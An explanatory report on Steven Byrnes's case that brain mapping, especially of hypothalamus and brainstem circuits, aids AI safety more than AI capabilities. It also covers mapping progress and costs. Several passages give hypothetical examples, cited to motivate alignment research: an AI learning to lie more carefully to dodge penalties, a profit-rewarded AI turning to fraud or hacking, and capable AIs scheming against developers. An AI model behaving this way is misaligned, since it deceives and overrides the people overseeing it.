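# Steven Byrnes's case that brain mapping helps AI safety more than AI capabilities

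## Before 2023: Byrnes's theory of the brain and why it matters for AI

In April 2023, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* that funders and scientists should speed up connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. He thought these maps would help researchers work out the circuits behind human drives, which could help people build safe AI, but would add little to knowledge of how to build powerful AI.

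"X-risk" is short for existential risk, here the risk that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently cripples civilization. The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss that risk at length, and rests on a theory of the brain that Byrnes had been developing for several years. Byrnes trained as a physicist. He told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that he took up AI safety as a hobby around 2018 or 2019 and taught himself neuroscience to pursue it, before a grant let him work on it full time.

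Byrnes presents the post as an exercise in differential technology development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in 2002. If most feasible technologies will be developed eventually, a funder may have little power to prevent a dangerous one but may still influence which technologies come before it. Choosing which ones to speed up requires forecasts so uncertain that Byrnes hopes only to do better than chance.

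### What a connectome records

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a brain and of the synapses between them, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. Jain and Lichtman (2026), reviewing two decades of the field, describe its maps as comprehensive and at "synaptic resolution". Researchers make connectomes from preserved tissue, so each one shows a single moment in one animal's life and cannot show how the connections change as the animal learns.

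A standard wiring map leaves out much else. Byrnes lists glia (the brain's cells other than neurons), signals that travel outside synapses, and gene expression (which genes each cell is using), which might itself store some information. He also lists neuropeptides, small signaling molecules that act on any cell with the right receptor, whether or not a synapse connects it to the cell that released them. The map shows neither these molecules nor their receptors.

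Even a more complete map would need interpretation. In *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind*, Gomez-Marin (2021) accused advocates of connectomics of habitually overpromising by charting synaptic connections and then writing as though they had explained behavior or thought. Byrnes concedes much of this. He expects connectome data to require a lot of interpretation and follow-up experiments, and he thinks researchers also need a prior idea of what a given circuit is for, which his theory is meant to supply.

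### A learner and a teacher in one skull

Byrnes set out the theory in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of fifteen posts that he first published in 2022 and has since turned into a book-length preprint. The theory sorts brain regions by whether they learn from scratch. Those that do make up what he calls the Learning Subsystem, which is more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume. This subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia, including the striatum, which helps select actions.

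Byrnes uses "from scratch" to mean that genes fix the learning algorithm and the rough layout of the network, while the adjustable values inside it, usually taken to be the strengths of synapses, start out random. Early output is therefore useless to the animal and improves only as experience and teaching signals change those values. This is a stronger claim than that the brain is plastic, because a brain circuit can change a stored value by following a fixed rule, just as a video game updates a player's health score without learning anything.

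The remaining tenth or less is the Steering Subsystem, mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. Byrnes compares its contents to "business logic", a programmer's term for code that spells out particular real-world rules, as tax software does. For instance, mice appear to have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, usually a bird, and makes them run. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have built this circuit out of the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch. Some of its neurons may come to represent birds, but the genome cannot specify in advance which ones. The Steering Subsystem therefore has its own visual center, the superior colliculus.

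Byrnes points out that the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of both subsystems, and that fruit flies have a learning center too. His theory may resemble the discredited "triune brain" theory, in which newer mammalian layers sit over a reptilian core, but he rejects that history. He does think the Learning Subsystem's share of the brain correlates with flexible intelligence. The telencephalon, which overlaps heavily with the Learning Subsystem, takes up 87 percent of brain volume in humans, 79 percent in chimpanzees, 51 percent in chickens and 22 percent in frogs.

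Hunger shows how the two parts work together. Suppose a child who is low on energy tastes cake for the first time. Low energy activates neurons in the hypothalamus that track the body's fuel, and while they are active, the Steering Subsystem treats eating as good. Nothing in the hypothalamus or brainstem represents cake as such, but a taste center in the brainstem detects the sugar. The Steering Subsystem responds with digestive reflexes and sends a reward signal to the Learning Subsystem.

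The brain has to learn the connection between cake and hunger, and Byrnes proposes that it does so through circuits he calls Thought Assessors. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains how they would work in *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk. Each one belongs to the Learning Subsystem, probably in or near the striatum, and learns to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem. It starts with inputs from many neurons and keeps those that improve its prediction, while the others fade. After a person has eaten a few slices of cake, the cortical pattern for "cake" predicts sugar, saliva and reward.

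So the next time the child is hungry and thinks "there is cake in the kitchen," the Thought Assessors send the Steering Subsystem a forecast in a form it can use. Because the hunger signal is active, the forecast produces a reward before any food appears. The reward strengthens this thought relative to competing ones, along with the plan to stand up, walk to the kitchen and open the box. When the child is full, the same thought produces a smaller reward, and the child drops the plan.

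Byrnes thinks that shame, friendship and the wish for justice have the same structure, and that there are perhaps hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors in all. Marblestone's example is the embarrassment of making a mistake in front of an admired scientist, which people feel even though the brainstem has no concept of a scientist.

### The reward function that someone has to write

Byrnes uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean an AI that can work out new things and carry out long plans on its own, as people and societies do. Brain-like AGI would do this using principles of learning and motivation similar to the brain's, whether engineers copied them or reinvented them. In a talk, *EAI Alignment Speaker Series #1*, he called brain-like AGI the very likely endpoint of AI research, "for better or worse", and he regards it as a threat to prepare for.

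The danger comes from the reward function, the rule that scores what a learning system does and so shapes its goals. In a chess program, this rule can be as simple as plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. In Byrnes's theory, the innate drives of the Steering Subsystem fill this role in people. A brain-like AGI would be a reinforcement learner that plans with a model of the world and picks the plans it predicts will bring reward, so its source code would contain what *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* calls a "reward function slot". Programmers cannot leave the slot empty. For example, MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero.

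Engineers can give a brain-like AI nearly any innate drives. A few, such as curiosity and some attraction to human speech, are probably necessary for intelligence, and Byrnes expects engineers to manage those without much trouble. He considers compassion and guilt optional. His main evidence is that high-functioning sociopaths plan, reason and understand other people perfectly well. This evidence is suggestive at best, because he draws on a couple of personal acquaintances and grants that such people have some social instincts, though unusual ones.

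If Byrnes is right, competition among developers will not lead them to build kindness into an AI's reward function. A firm that wants an AI to make money will reward it for increasing a bank balance, and this will work until the AI is capable enough to find that fraud or hacking increases the balance faster. He thinks better intentions would not be enough, because nobody yet knows how to write any reward function that would reliably keep such an AI under control. By his estimate, neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how rewards change a learner's behavior and almost none on how the brain computes the reward.

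He therefore puts the second question at the top of his research agenda, giving five stars out of five to reverse-engineering human social instincts. He gives four to a general field of reward function design, which would give engineers the theory they need to use what is learned about those instincts. He gives three to checking whether his neuroscience is correct, though he adds that if it is wrong, readers should discard the rest of the series too.

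Byrnes revised the series in January 2026. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* he keeps the core of the theory and gives more attention to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. He denies that they are AGI. His test is whether an AI can found a company and build it up over years to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human intervention, and he judged that current models fail it "wildly, comically". He also argues that language models get most of their ability from imitating human text. He says imitation makes them fairly obedient but also keeps them from figuring things out far beyond what people already know, so their good behavior doesn't show how a brain-like AGI would act.

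Models have advanced a good deal since he wrote that. Marblestone says that if large language models can reach general intelligence without continual learning or an explicit model of the world, Byrnes's picture of the brain has little to offer AI safety. Byrnes estimates that superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, but adds that it could come sooner or later.

### Testing the division

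Evidence that deep brain regions can produce specific motives is fairly strong. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that drive aggression, and others that drive parenting. Marblestone cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on hypothalamic neurons that make isolated mice seek company. Doctors have triggered despair and shame in patients by stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus. These experiments show that such cells take part in a motive and can trigger it, but not how much the cortex contributes under ordinary conditions.

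Counting cell types offers a different kind of test. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint posted in February 2026, draws on four atlases of the mouse brain that appeared in 2023. The atlas teams measured which genes individual cells were using, sorted the cells into thousands of types, and mapped where each type occurs. The atlases show the greatest variety in the brainstem, the pallidum and the interbrain (the hypothalamus and thalamus). The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum repeat largely the same types from place to place. Neuroscientists had long expected the cortex to be the most varied region, and one estimate, extrapolated from the retina, put the number of types there at 1,000.

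The preprint expresses the contrast as two power laws. The number of cell types in a region grows roughly as N^a, where N is the number of neurons. The exponent a is below 1 in the learning regions, where cell types increase more slowly than neurons, and above 1 in the steering regions, where they increase faster. The proposed explanation is that a general learning algorithm can grow by copying one module, much as engineers enlarge a neural network, whereas every innate behavior needs its own circuitry. Swallowing, for example, needs a brainstem circuit that activates dozens of head muscles in sequence and coordinates them with breathing.

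This fits Byrnes's theory well, but it is not an independent check. The preprint, *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, credits Byrnes with inspiring the subsystem concept and helping with the writing, so the analysis started from his division. The boundary between the subsystems is also unclear. Byrnes placed the thalamus among the learning regions in 2023, while the preprint counts the interbrain among the most varied areas and assigns the thalamus to neither subsystem. More seriously, a count of cell types cannot settle whether the cortex starts out untrained, since genes might lay down useful wiring among a few repeated types. The data also come from mice, and Byrnes worries that human social drives may differ even from those of chimpanzees.

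One likely reason a reward needs its own type of cell is that the genome cannot address neurons one by one. It can give a class of cells a molecular identity that helps determine what they connect to. Patrick Mineault, a computational neuroscientist whom the Lifeboat Foundation quotes, used to lean toward treating cell types as an "implementation detail" but began to reconsider after talking with Byrnes, Marblestone and others. The atlases also revealed dozens of neuropeptide systems, many of them originating in steering cells, so some of the information missing from a plain connectome concerns the regions where Byrnes most wants data.

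Many researchers reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. In his 2026 revision, Byrnes lists the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and most evolutionary psychologists among them. These psychologists, who include Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, hold that evolution built specialized modules into the mind. Others who reject the claim liken the cortex to a pretrained network that can already do useful things at birth. Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly on his own side and, with some reservations, Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who both build AI on ideas from the brain.

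The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behavior comes from the genome, which gives animals highly structured wiring at birth, and that clever learning algorithms explain less of it than AI researchers suppose. Byrnes can accept part of this, because his Steering Subsystem is also innate. They disagree about how much innate structure the cortex has. If it has a lot, a map of the cortex would reveal evolved design as well as the traces of one animal's experience, and might teach engineers more than Byrnes expects.

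His other claim, that all motives trace back to the Steering Subsystem, has drawn milder objections. One reader of the series asked whether curiosity might arise from how the forebrain is organized. Byrnes replied that when a forebrain signal feeds a brainstem reward circuit, it is somewhat arbitrary which of the two to credit, though he usually finds it more sensible to credit the brainstem. A basal ganglia researcher who accepts most of his model leans toward thinking that much of what adults value is arbitrary with respect to their innate rewards. If so, engineers who knew the reward function would learn less from it about the values that develop.

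### Marblestone's 2021 post

Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs the research organization Convergent Research, connected brain maps with AI safety before Byrnes did. In his 2023 post, Byrnes credits a 2021 post by Marblestone "along similar lines" and thanks him for criticizing a draft. Marblestone came to the subject through his 2016 proposal that evolution gave the brain many specialized cost functions, the counterpart of rewards, each training a different part of the cortex.

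Marblestone has since argued for brain mapping with Andrew Payne in IFP's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They note that nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal. The cubic-millimeter maps made so far with electron microscopes come from the cortex and miss the deep structures that matter most for reward and social behavior. But Marblestone also warns in *Asterisk* that even a perfect understanding of how brains steer themselves might not carry over to an artificial superintelligence.

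Byrnes and his ally Marblestone disagree about the "secret sauce" of human intelligence. Byrnes says it is the large-scale learning algorithms. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone thinks it is the reward functions, and that they help explain how people learn so much from so little. If Marblestone is right, a map of the Steering Subsystem could help engineers make AI more capable as well as safer.

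## April 2023: the argument step by step

Byrnes's case for connectomics has four premises:

1. It would be better for people to understand the Steering Subsystem before they understand the cortex.
2. It would be better for them to understand the cortex later rather than sooner.
3. Better wiring maps would help only slightly with understanding how the cortex learns.
4. The same maps would help greatly with understanding the hypothalamus and brainstem.

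The first two claims describe the order of discovery that Byrnes hopes for, and the other two imply that connectomics would make that order more likely. He needs all four because if maps sped up work on both parts of the brain equally, people would learn more about drives but also reach AGI sooner, and he would have to weigh one against the other. He also makes a separate argument based on whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular person's mind into software.

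### Drives first

Byrnes thinks people will start building superhuman AGI almost as soon as someone works out the learning algorithms of the cortex and its partner regions. If nobody understands the Steering Subsystem by then, developers who want to make their AI compassionate may have no idea how.

He describes how this might go in the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, his annual review. Developers try obvious reward functions and look for impressive results. When the AI misbehaves, they switch it off, fix the problem and try again. That works while the AI is weak, but eventually a failed attempt could be catastrophic. Developers who notice in time will search the published research for a reward function that works, and Byrnes wants them to find one. By then they would have little time to start the neuroscience. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he assumes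 rival groups would be at most a year or two behind the first, and quite possibly only a few months.

Byrnes thinks research is going in the wrong order. Nearly all the best neuroscientists with a talent for AI study the learning regions, and the cortex is also easier to study because its structure is fairly uniform. AI research has a similar imbalance. He guesses in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximize it.

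This premise depends on Byrnes's two-subsystem theory and on two further assumptions: that human kindness comes largely from innate drives, and that some version of those drives would still do good inside a machine. Byrnes is unsure about the second assumption.

### More time before anyone understands the cortex

Byrnes wants a delay mainly because it would leave more time for alignment research. He considers two other effects of waiting and thinks neither matters nearly as much.

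First, a delay would give other kinds of AI, such as large language models, more time to reach AGI. In 2023 Byrnes expected language models to stall before reaching AGI. If they didn't, he thought they would get there too soon for any other research program to matter. He also couldn't tell which kind of AGI would be safer. The premise is therefore conditional, because the date when people understand the cortex matters much less if language models have already produced AGI.

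Second, the rest of the world would change in the meantime. Computer security and relations between countries could get better or worse, and each year brings some chance of an engineered pandemic. Chips will probably get cheaper, which would let more groups build AGI once someone had found the algorithm. Byrnes thought that these changes, taken together, didn't strongly favor either earlier or later AGI, so the premise depends on alignment researchers using the extra years well.

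### Why a map of the cortex would reveal little about learning

Byrnes argues that, in machine-learning terms, a map of the cortex mainly records the parameters of a trained model and gives only indirect evidence about the algorithm that trained the model.

A very small neural network shows the difference. Suppose it has one artificial neuron, which estimates taxi fares by multiplying the distance by a weight, *w*, and adding a constant, *b*:

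fare = *w* × miles + *b*

The training data consist of two rides, one mile for $5 and four miles for $11. After training, *w* is 2 and *b* is 3, which fits both rides exactly.

Several training methods would produce these numbers. One is gradient descent, the standard method in AI, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter to reduce the error. If both parameters start at zero, the network's output for the four-mile ride is $0, which is $11 too low. With a step size of 0.01, *w* goes up by 0.01 × 11 × 4 = 0.44 and *b* by 0.01 × 11 = 0.11. After many such steps, *w* settles at 2 and *b* at 3. Another method is to change a parameter at random and keep the change if the total error falls. A third is to use algebra. Three extra miles cost $6, so *w* is 2, and *b* must then be 3.

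Anyone can read the taxi company's prices from the finished network. But the 2 and the 3 are the same whichever method produced them, so you can't tell from them how the network learned. To build a network that could learn something else, an engineer would still need a training method.

The brain is a less extreme case. Many sets of weights in a large network can fit the same data, and the training method affects which set the network ends up with, so the weights contain clues about the method. A map also shows which types of cell connect to which, which limits the learning rules the tissue could be running.

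Byrnes answers that more maps would add little to what scientists already have. By 2023 they had mapped a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex and published probably hundreds of thousands of papers on the structure of the cortex. If the cortex runs much the same algorithm throughout, a small sample should show the basic layout almost as well as a whole brain would. This premise depends on the cortex being fairly uniform and starting out untrained. It also depends on the claim that a larger wiring map wouldn't supply the missing facts about learning, which critics questioned in 2026.

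### Why a map of the steering circuits would reveal more

In Byrnes's theory, genes specify the circuits of the Steering Subsystem, so a map of the hypothalamus or brainstem would show much of the subsystem's design. These regions also contain many one-off circuits, and studying one may reveal little about its neighbor. Scientists have examined the hunger circuits closely because they are relevant to obesity, but have had less reason to examine circuits with no link to a well-studied disease.

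Byrnes's enthusiasm comes partly from using this sort of data. He has read probably hundreds of papers on neural tracer measurements, in which researchers label a small group of neurons and trace where their fibers lead. He calls this the "artisanal" form of connectomics and says he would trade twenty papers based on fMRI brain scans for one tracer paper.

In 2026 he gave rough figures for the size of the job. The Steering Subsystem has a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, he wrote, and scientists carefully characterize about ten more each year. If there are 3,000 groups, the calculation is:

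3,000 groups ÷ 10 groups per year = 300 years

At the present rate of ten groups a year, scientists would take 200 years to characterize 2,000 groups and 500 years to characterize 5,000. To finish 3,000 in 20 years, they would have to characterize 150 a year, fifteen times the present rate.

These figures are very uncertain. In the 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes wrote of "hundreds" of tiny cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Studying 500 groups at ten a year would take 50 years. AI safety researchers wouldn't need all of them. If 100 groups produced the important social instincts and scientists knew which ones, the work would take ten years. They don't know, but Byrnes thinks a map would help them choose.

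He gives an example in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), where he proposes that the Steering Subsystem has a signal that switches on when someone sees, hears or thinks about another person. His best guess is that it comes from one of the small cell groups in the medial preoptic hypothalamus. To find it, researchers could locate an innate circuit that detects faces, trace where its output goes, and study each destination in turn.

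Researchers would first have to find the face detector, and Byrnes isn't certain which part of the brainstem contains it. With a complete map, they could then look up the groups of neurons it sends signals to and use those as a shortlist. To identify the right group, they would need experiments on living animals, for instance switching each group on or off to see whether social behavior changed.

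### What a designer could learn from social instincts

Suppose a programmer wants an AI to be honest and gives it a negative reward for lying. The program can apply the penalty only when it detects a lie, so in practice it penalizes getting caught, and the AI may learn to lie more carefully.

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behavior and the state of the world. In *Reward Function Design* he argues that almost every reward function in the AI literature is behaviorist, and that they would all eventually lead a capable AI to scheme against its developers. Marblestone and Payne, writing for IFP, make the related point that human feedback trains a language model's outward behavior but seems to leave its internal drives untouched.

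Thoughts can also trigger rewards in humans, as when the hungry child thinks of cake. Rewards for social thoughts are harder to explain. Someone who realizes that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment feels good immediately, so the Steering Subsystem must somehow detect an idea that the cortex has learned. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. If scientists discovered how the brain solves it, engineers might be able to write a reward function that responds to what an AI is thinking as well as what it does.

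Byrnes's proposed solution starts with the signal for thinking about another person, which briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings. Any feeling the cortex represents at that moment is likely to be its estimate of the other person's feelings, and the Steering Subsystem can issue a reward or punishment in response. If a friend seems to be in pain, for example, the observer gets an unpleasant feeling that motivates them to help. Byrnes is confident that the brain has innate detectors for other people. He is less sure about the attention step, and he regards the specific drives he builds on it as speculative.

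*Social drives 1* (2025) divides this circuit's output into four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about the observer.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about the observer |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: wanting friends to be happy | Approval Reward: wanting friends to like and admire oneself |
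| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick fights with enemies |

Byrnes would leave both enemy rewards out of an AI. He would also be wary of using Sympathy Reward alone, because a powerful AI that wanted only to make people feel good might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. He thinks Approval Reward makes people proud of being honest and respecting what others want, and that it could restrain such an AI. Sympathy can also fail because seeing a friend suffer is unpleasant, so people sometimes look away or persuade themselves that the friend is fine.

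Even a full understanding of these drives might not be enough. In December 2025, Byrnes said his biggest concern about this plan was that human social instincts may have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed and lives in a human society with some balance of power. An AI that could overpower everyone would not be constrained by such a balance.

His own work also leaves it unclear how much maps would help. He developed his 2024 hypothesis from existing research, then sensed diminishing returns from neuroscience and spent 2025 on the harder task of applying what he had learned to AI. A lack of brain data doesn't seem to have been his main obstacle that year, though he still says that testing his hypotheses requires connectomic data and other experiments. One forum reviewer of the 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research* doubts that the program will produce an explicit account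 of human values that engineers can program into an AI. The reviewer thinks it could still supply a few facts about people, such as how much computation their brains do, that other methods of inferring their values might need.

### The separate argument from whole brain emulation

A whole brain emulation (WBE) is a computer program that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to think and act as the brain's owner would. Byrnes likes the idea because people would know roughly what to expect. If the person is kind and reasonably smart, the emulation should be too, whereas another sort of AGI might have alien motives and unknown abilities.

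Byrnes suggests several uses for emulations. Many copies could run at high speed and spend centuries of subjective time working on alignment. Governments could allow emulations and ban every other form of AGI. Engineers might also make an emulation more powerful by enlarging its cortex while keeping its innate drives, though he doesn't know whether that would be safe. A forum reviewer of the 2023 post added that an AI could study an emulation to infer human values, which might work even if the emulation ran too slowly for other uses.

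Byrnes had long thought that brain emulation was unlikely to arrive before brain-like AGI. To emulate a brain, scientists would have to understand its learning algorithms, and someone could then use that knowledge to build brain-like AGI before the emulation was ready. But if a human connectome were already stored when scientists worked out the algorithms, they could start on an emulation immediately. Byrnes thought the two technologies might then arrive at almost the same time, and that with secrecy and luck there could be a year or more in which only emulations existed.

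In a footnote, Byrnes gives four reasons why emulation might still take years longer. The best way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip may differ from the way neurons run them, so engineers might have to convert a person's memories into a new format and could lose some. Engineers could also build AGI with artificial substitutes for parts of the brain they didn't yet understand, while an emulation would need the real design. The scan might lack essential data, such as memories stored through gene expression, although he doubts that neurons store most memories this way. Finally, an adult brain has learned to control a particular body and might adapt poorly to life without it.

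The order of discovery also matters for emulation. If scientists understood the cortex before the Steering Subsystem, their emulations might be as clever as the people they came from but have the wrong drives. Byrnes suggests researchers could perhaps run such an emulation for about a minute, before it became too deranged, and ask it what felt wrong.

Some people hope to avoid having to understand the brain. The economist Robin Hanson argues that the brain's function is to process signals, so a computer that reproduced the signal processing of every cell would reproduce the mind. Byrnes disputed this later in 2023 in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*.

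Byrnes gives the example of oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus. While a mother nurses, these cells fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of oxytocin that makes her milk flow. No synapses or electrical junctions link them. Researchers took decades to build a model that reproduced the pulses, even though the cells were unusually easy to study and everyone knew what the model had to do. In the 2008 model, the cells coordinate by releasing chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that usually receive signals.

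Another example is how animals learn to avoid a food that made them sick hours earlier. New tastes trigger chemical changes in some cortical neurons that last for three to eight hours, so an experimenter who recorded a neuron for a few seconds at a time would miss them. Byrnes also points to the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Scientists have long had its connectome, but as far as he knew in 2023, no simulation built up from those neurons could reproduce all of its behavior.

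These examples make a good case that copying a brain cell by cell would be very hard. But the oxytocin example counts somewhat against Byrnes's hopes for mapping the hypothalamus, since a wiring map would show no connection between the cells that fire together. He would answer that someone trying to understand the brain can note that these cells release pulses during nursing and leave the mechanism for later. That is reasonable, but scientists learned what the cells do from experiments on living animals.

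Byrnes says he wishes he were wrong about copying without understanding, because an emulation that nobody understood would be safer. People could run it but not improve it. If they understood it, someone could give it ten times as many cortical neurons and replace its drives with a desire to maximize a company's share price. He expects the knowledge to leak, so he thinks any period with emulations but no other brain-like AGI would last a couple of years at most.

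Both routes to emulation start with a complete human connectome, and Byrnes argues that people who disagree about the later steps should still want one. In 2023 he thought it was "not crazy" to hope for maps of whole human brains in the 2030s.

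## 2023 to 2026: progress in mapping, public funding and the question of time

In 2023, Byrnes hoped for maps of whole primate brains in the 2020s and whole human brains in the 2030s, "if all goes well". A software engineer in a Princeton connectomics laboratory, who posts as rmorey, replied that this was too optimistic. After talking with neuroscientist colleagues, rmorey thought a whole mouse brain might take roughly a decade, itself a somewhat optimistic estimate, and primate brains might take a few decades. The greatest bottleneck was proofreading, in which people correct software's errors in tracing neurons through brain images.

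Byrnes answered that he didn't expect such maps on those dates. By "not crazy to hope" he meant only that they were not completely impossible, and he agreed that existing methods could not scale up without an insane amount of money. That claim is too weak for a funder to plan around. More than three years later, nobody has mapped the whole brain of any mammal. A primate map before 2030 now looks very unlikely, and rmorey's forecast is holding up better than Byrnes's hope.

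### What scientists have mapped

The first complete connectome, of a roundworm with about 300 neurons, took a decade of manual work. Jain and Lichtman contrast it with a later project that mapped eight worms in two years. Larger animals are still much harder to map.

In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published its map of a cubic millimeter of mouse brain, the same piece of cortex Byrnes had cited in 2023. De Miguel (2025), in *Mouse brain structure and function shown on high-resolution map*, called it the most complete map of a mammal's brain at that resolution. The consortium also recorded the activity of neurons in the same tissue, so researchers can compare a cell's activity with its connections.

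Most of the tracing remains unfinished. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the consortium comprehensively traced only about 1,500 neurons, which took years of human revision and more than a million manual fixes, or over 600 per neuron.

The largest finished map by number of neurons is of a male fruit fly. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published it in September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It covers the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) count 125 million connections in the map.

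| | Volume | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Male fly nervous system (2026) | 0.08 cubic millimeters | about 166,700, all proofread |
| Piece of mouse cortex (2025) | 1 cubic millimeter | about 1,500 comprehensively traced |
| Whole mouse brain | about 500 cubic millimeters | no map yet |
| Whole human brain | about a million cubic millimeters | 86 billion, no map yet |

Proofreading the fly took 44 person-years. A mouse brain is about 6,500 times larger, so at the same rate it would take:

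44 person-years × 6,500 = 286,000 person-years

Tracing software is improving, so nobody expects to pay that full cost. Januszewski and Jain, who work on brain mapping at Google, describe one recent gain, which came from training the software on synthetic neurons. They expect a fully proofread map of a larval zebrafish brain next, along with part of a mouse brain, and say a model of the human brain "remains out of reach".

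Januszewski and Jain also describe a result that complicates Byrnes's claim that wiring maps reveal little about learning. A team led by Columbia University mapped part of the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish and combined the map with other data. Januszewski and Jain say this produced the most complete mechanistic model of learning in any vertebrate brain so far. The circuit resembles the cerebellum, which Byrnes counts among the learning regions. The map evidently helped explain the learning, though it was not enough on its own.

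### What two sexes of fly show about social circuits

Byrnes wants maps mainly so that researchers can find the circuits behind social drives, and fruit flies offer the best test so far of whether that works. Males court and fight in ways that females don't, and genes largely determine the difference. Berg and colleagues compared their map of a male fly with earlier maps of female brains, matching neurons by shape and connections.

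Most cell types are the same in both sexes. In the published paper, Berg and colleagues count 8,069 such types, 138 that occur in both sexes but differ in form, 289 that occur only in males and 71 that occur only in females. The male therefore has 427 types that are male-only or differ in form, about one in twenty of its roughly 8,500. These neurons have a wide influence. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that they make up just under 5 percent of the neurons in the male brain, but that 12 percent of the neurons there show wiring differences.

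Sensory and motor neurons are largely the same in male and female flies. The differences cluster in higher brain centers, where the same sight or smell enters different circuits depending on the fly's sex. Comparing the maps produced a fairly short list of candidate circuits, which is encouraging for Byrnes.

The list could also be checked against two genes, *fruitless* and *doublesex*, that biologists already knew control sexual behavior in flies. In the 2025 preprint of the study, Berg, Beckett and colleagues report that the neurons that differ between the sexes largely, but not completely, match those that use these genes.

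But fly researchers could draw on decades of genetics. *Sexually-dimorphic neurons in the Drosophila whole-brain connectome*, an earlier study of a female fly, found 91 probable cell types linked to the two genes by comparing shapes in the map with microscope images of neurons that biologists had already identified. Researchers also learned from experiments on living flies that a group of male neurons called P1 promotes courtship song and aggression. Nobody has a comparable list of genes that mark the neurons for human compassion.

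Comparing the sexes also misses any drives that males and females share, which probably include most of the drives Byrnes cares about. To find those, researchers could compare species with different social lives. That would be harder, because species also differ in many ways unrelated to social behavior, and a neuron in one mammal's brain may have no exact counterpart in another's.

Virgin female mice care for pups, while virgin males kill them. Berg and colleagues cite work that traces this difference to a group of inhibitory neurons in the medial amygdala, but they add that mapping the whole circuit behind such behavior in rodents is still "intractable". The location of these neurons also poses a difficulty for Byrnes, who places the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem. If innate social circuits extend into it, a map of only the hypothalamus and brainstem would miss part of them.

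### E11 Bio's attempt to cut the cost

When Byrnes defended his hopes in 2023, he pointed to a technique under development at E11 Bio, a nonprofit that aims to make brain mapping cheap. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (2024), E11 Bio's chief executive, Payne, estimated that proofreading one mouse brain mapped with electron microscopes would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and that proofreading accounts for more than 95 percent of the total cost of a map. Payne predicted that E11 Bio's method, PRISM, could cut the total at least a hundredfold and make a mouse connectome possible within five years, by the end of 2029.

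PRISM tries to make each neuron easy to tell from its neighbors. Researchers inject a mouse's brain with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 proteins that fill the whole cell. Every neuron picks up a random few of the viruses and makes the corresponding proteins, and this combination serves as its barcode. Since each protein is either present or absent, the number of possible barcodes, leaving out the empty one, is:

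2^18 − 1 = 262,143

The researchers then embed slices of the brain in a gel that swells to five times its original width, so that an ordinary light microscope can show details that would otherwise require an electron microscope. They stain a few proteins, photograph the tissue and wash it, for seven rounds in total. Software then uses the barcodes to find the boundaries between neurons and to rejoin pieces of a neuron that it had wrongly separated.

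In October 2025, Payne and colleagues reported a test on mouse hippocampus in which software traced labeled neurons eight times farther before making an error than it did with single-color images. The software could also reconnect neurons across missing tissue. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of gaps hundreds of microns wide. Without this ability, a lost or damaged slice can break a map into separate chunks.

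PRISM may also provide some information that a plain wiring diagram leaves out. The team stained five synaptic proteins, which let them tell excitatory from inhibitory connections. Payne wants to add markers for cell types and ion channels.

The eightfold gain doesn't translate directly into savings on the estimated cost of $7 billion to $21 billion, because E11 Bio measured the gain against single-color light microscopy and the estimate is based on electron microscopy. The gain also applies only to neurons that had a barcode. About 80 percent of the cells in the test had a unique barcode, and a whole brain would need far more barcodes to tell its neurons apart.

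Even software that eliminated proofreading would not be enough to cut costs a hundredfold. If a map costs $100 and proofreading accounts for $95 of that, eliminating it leaves $5, a twentyfold saving. To get down to $1, E11 Bio would also have to make everything else five times cheaper. Payne thinks it can, because light microscopes cost about a tenth as much as electron microscopes for similar work and newer software needs much less computing power.

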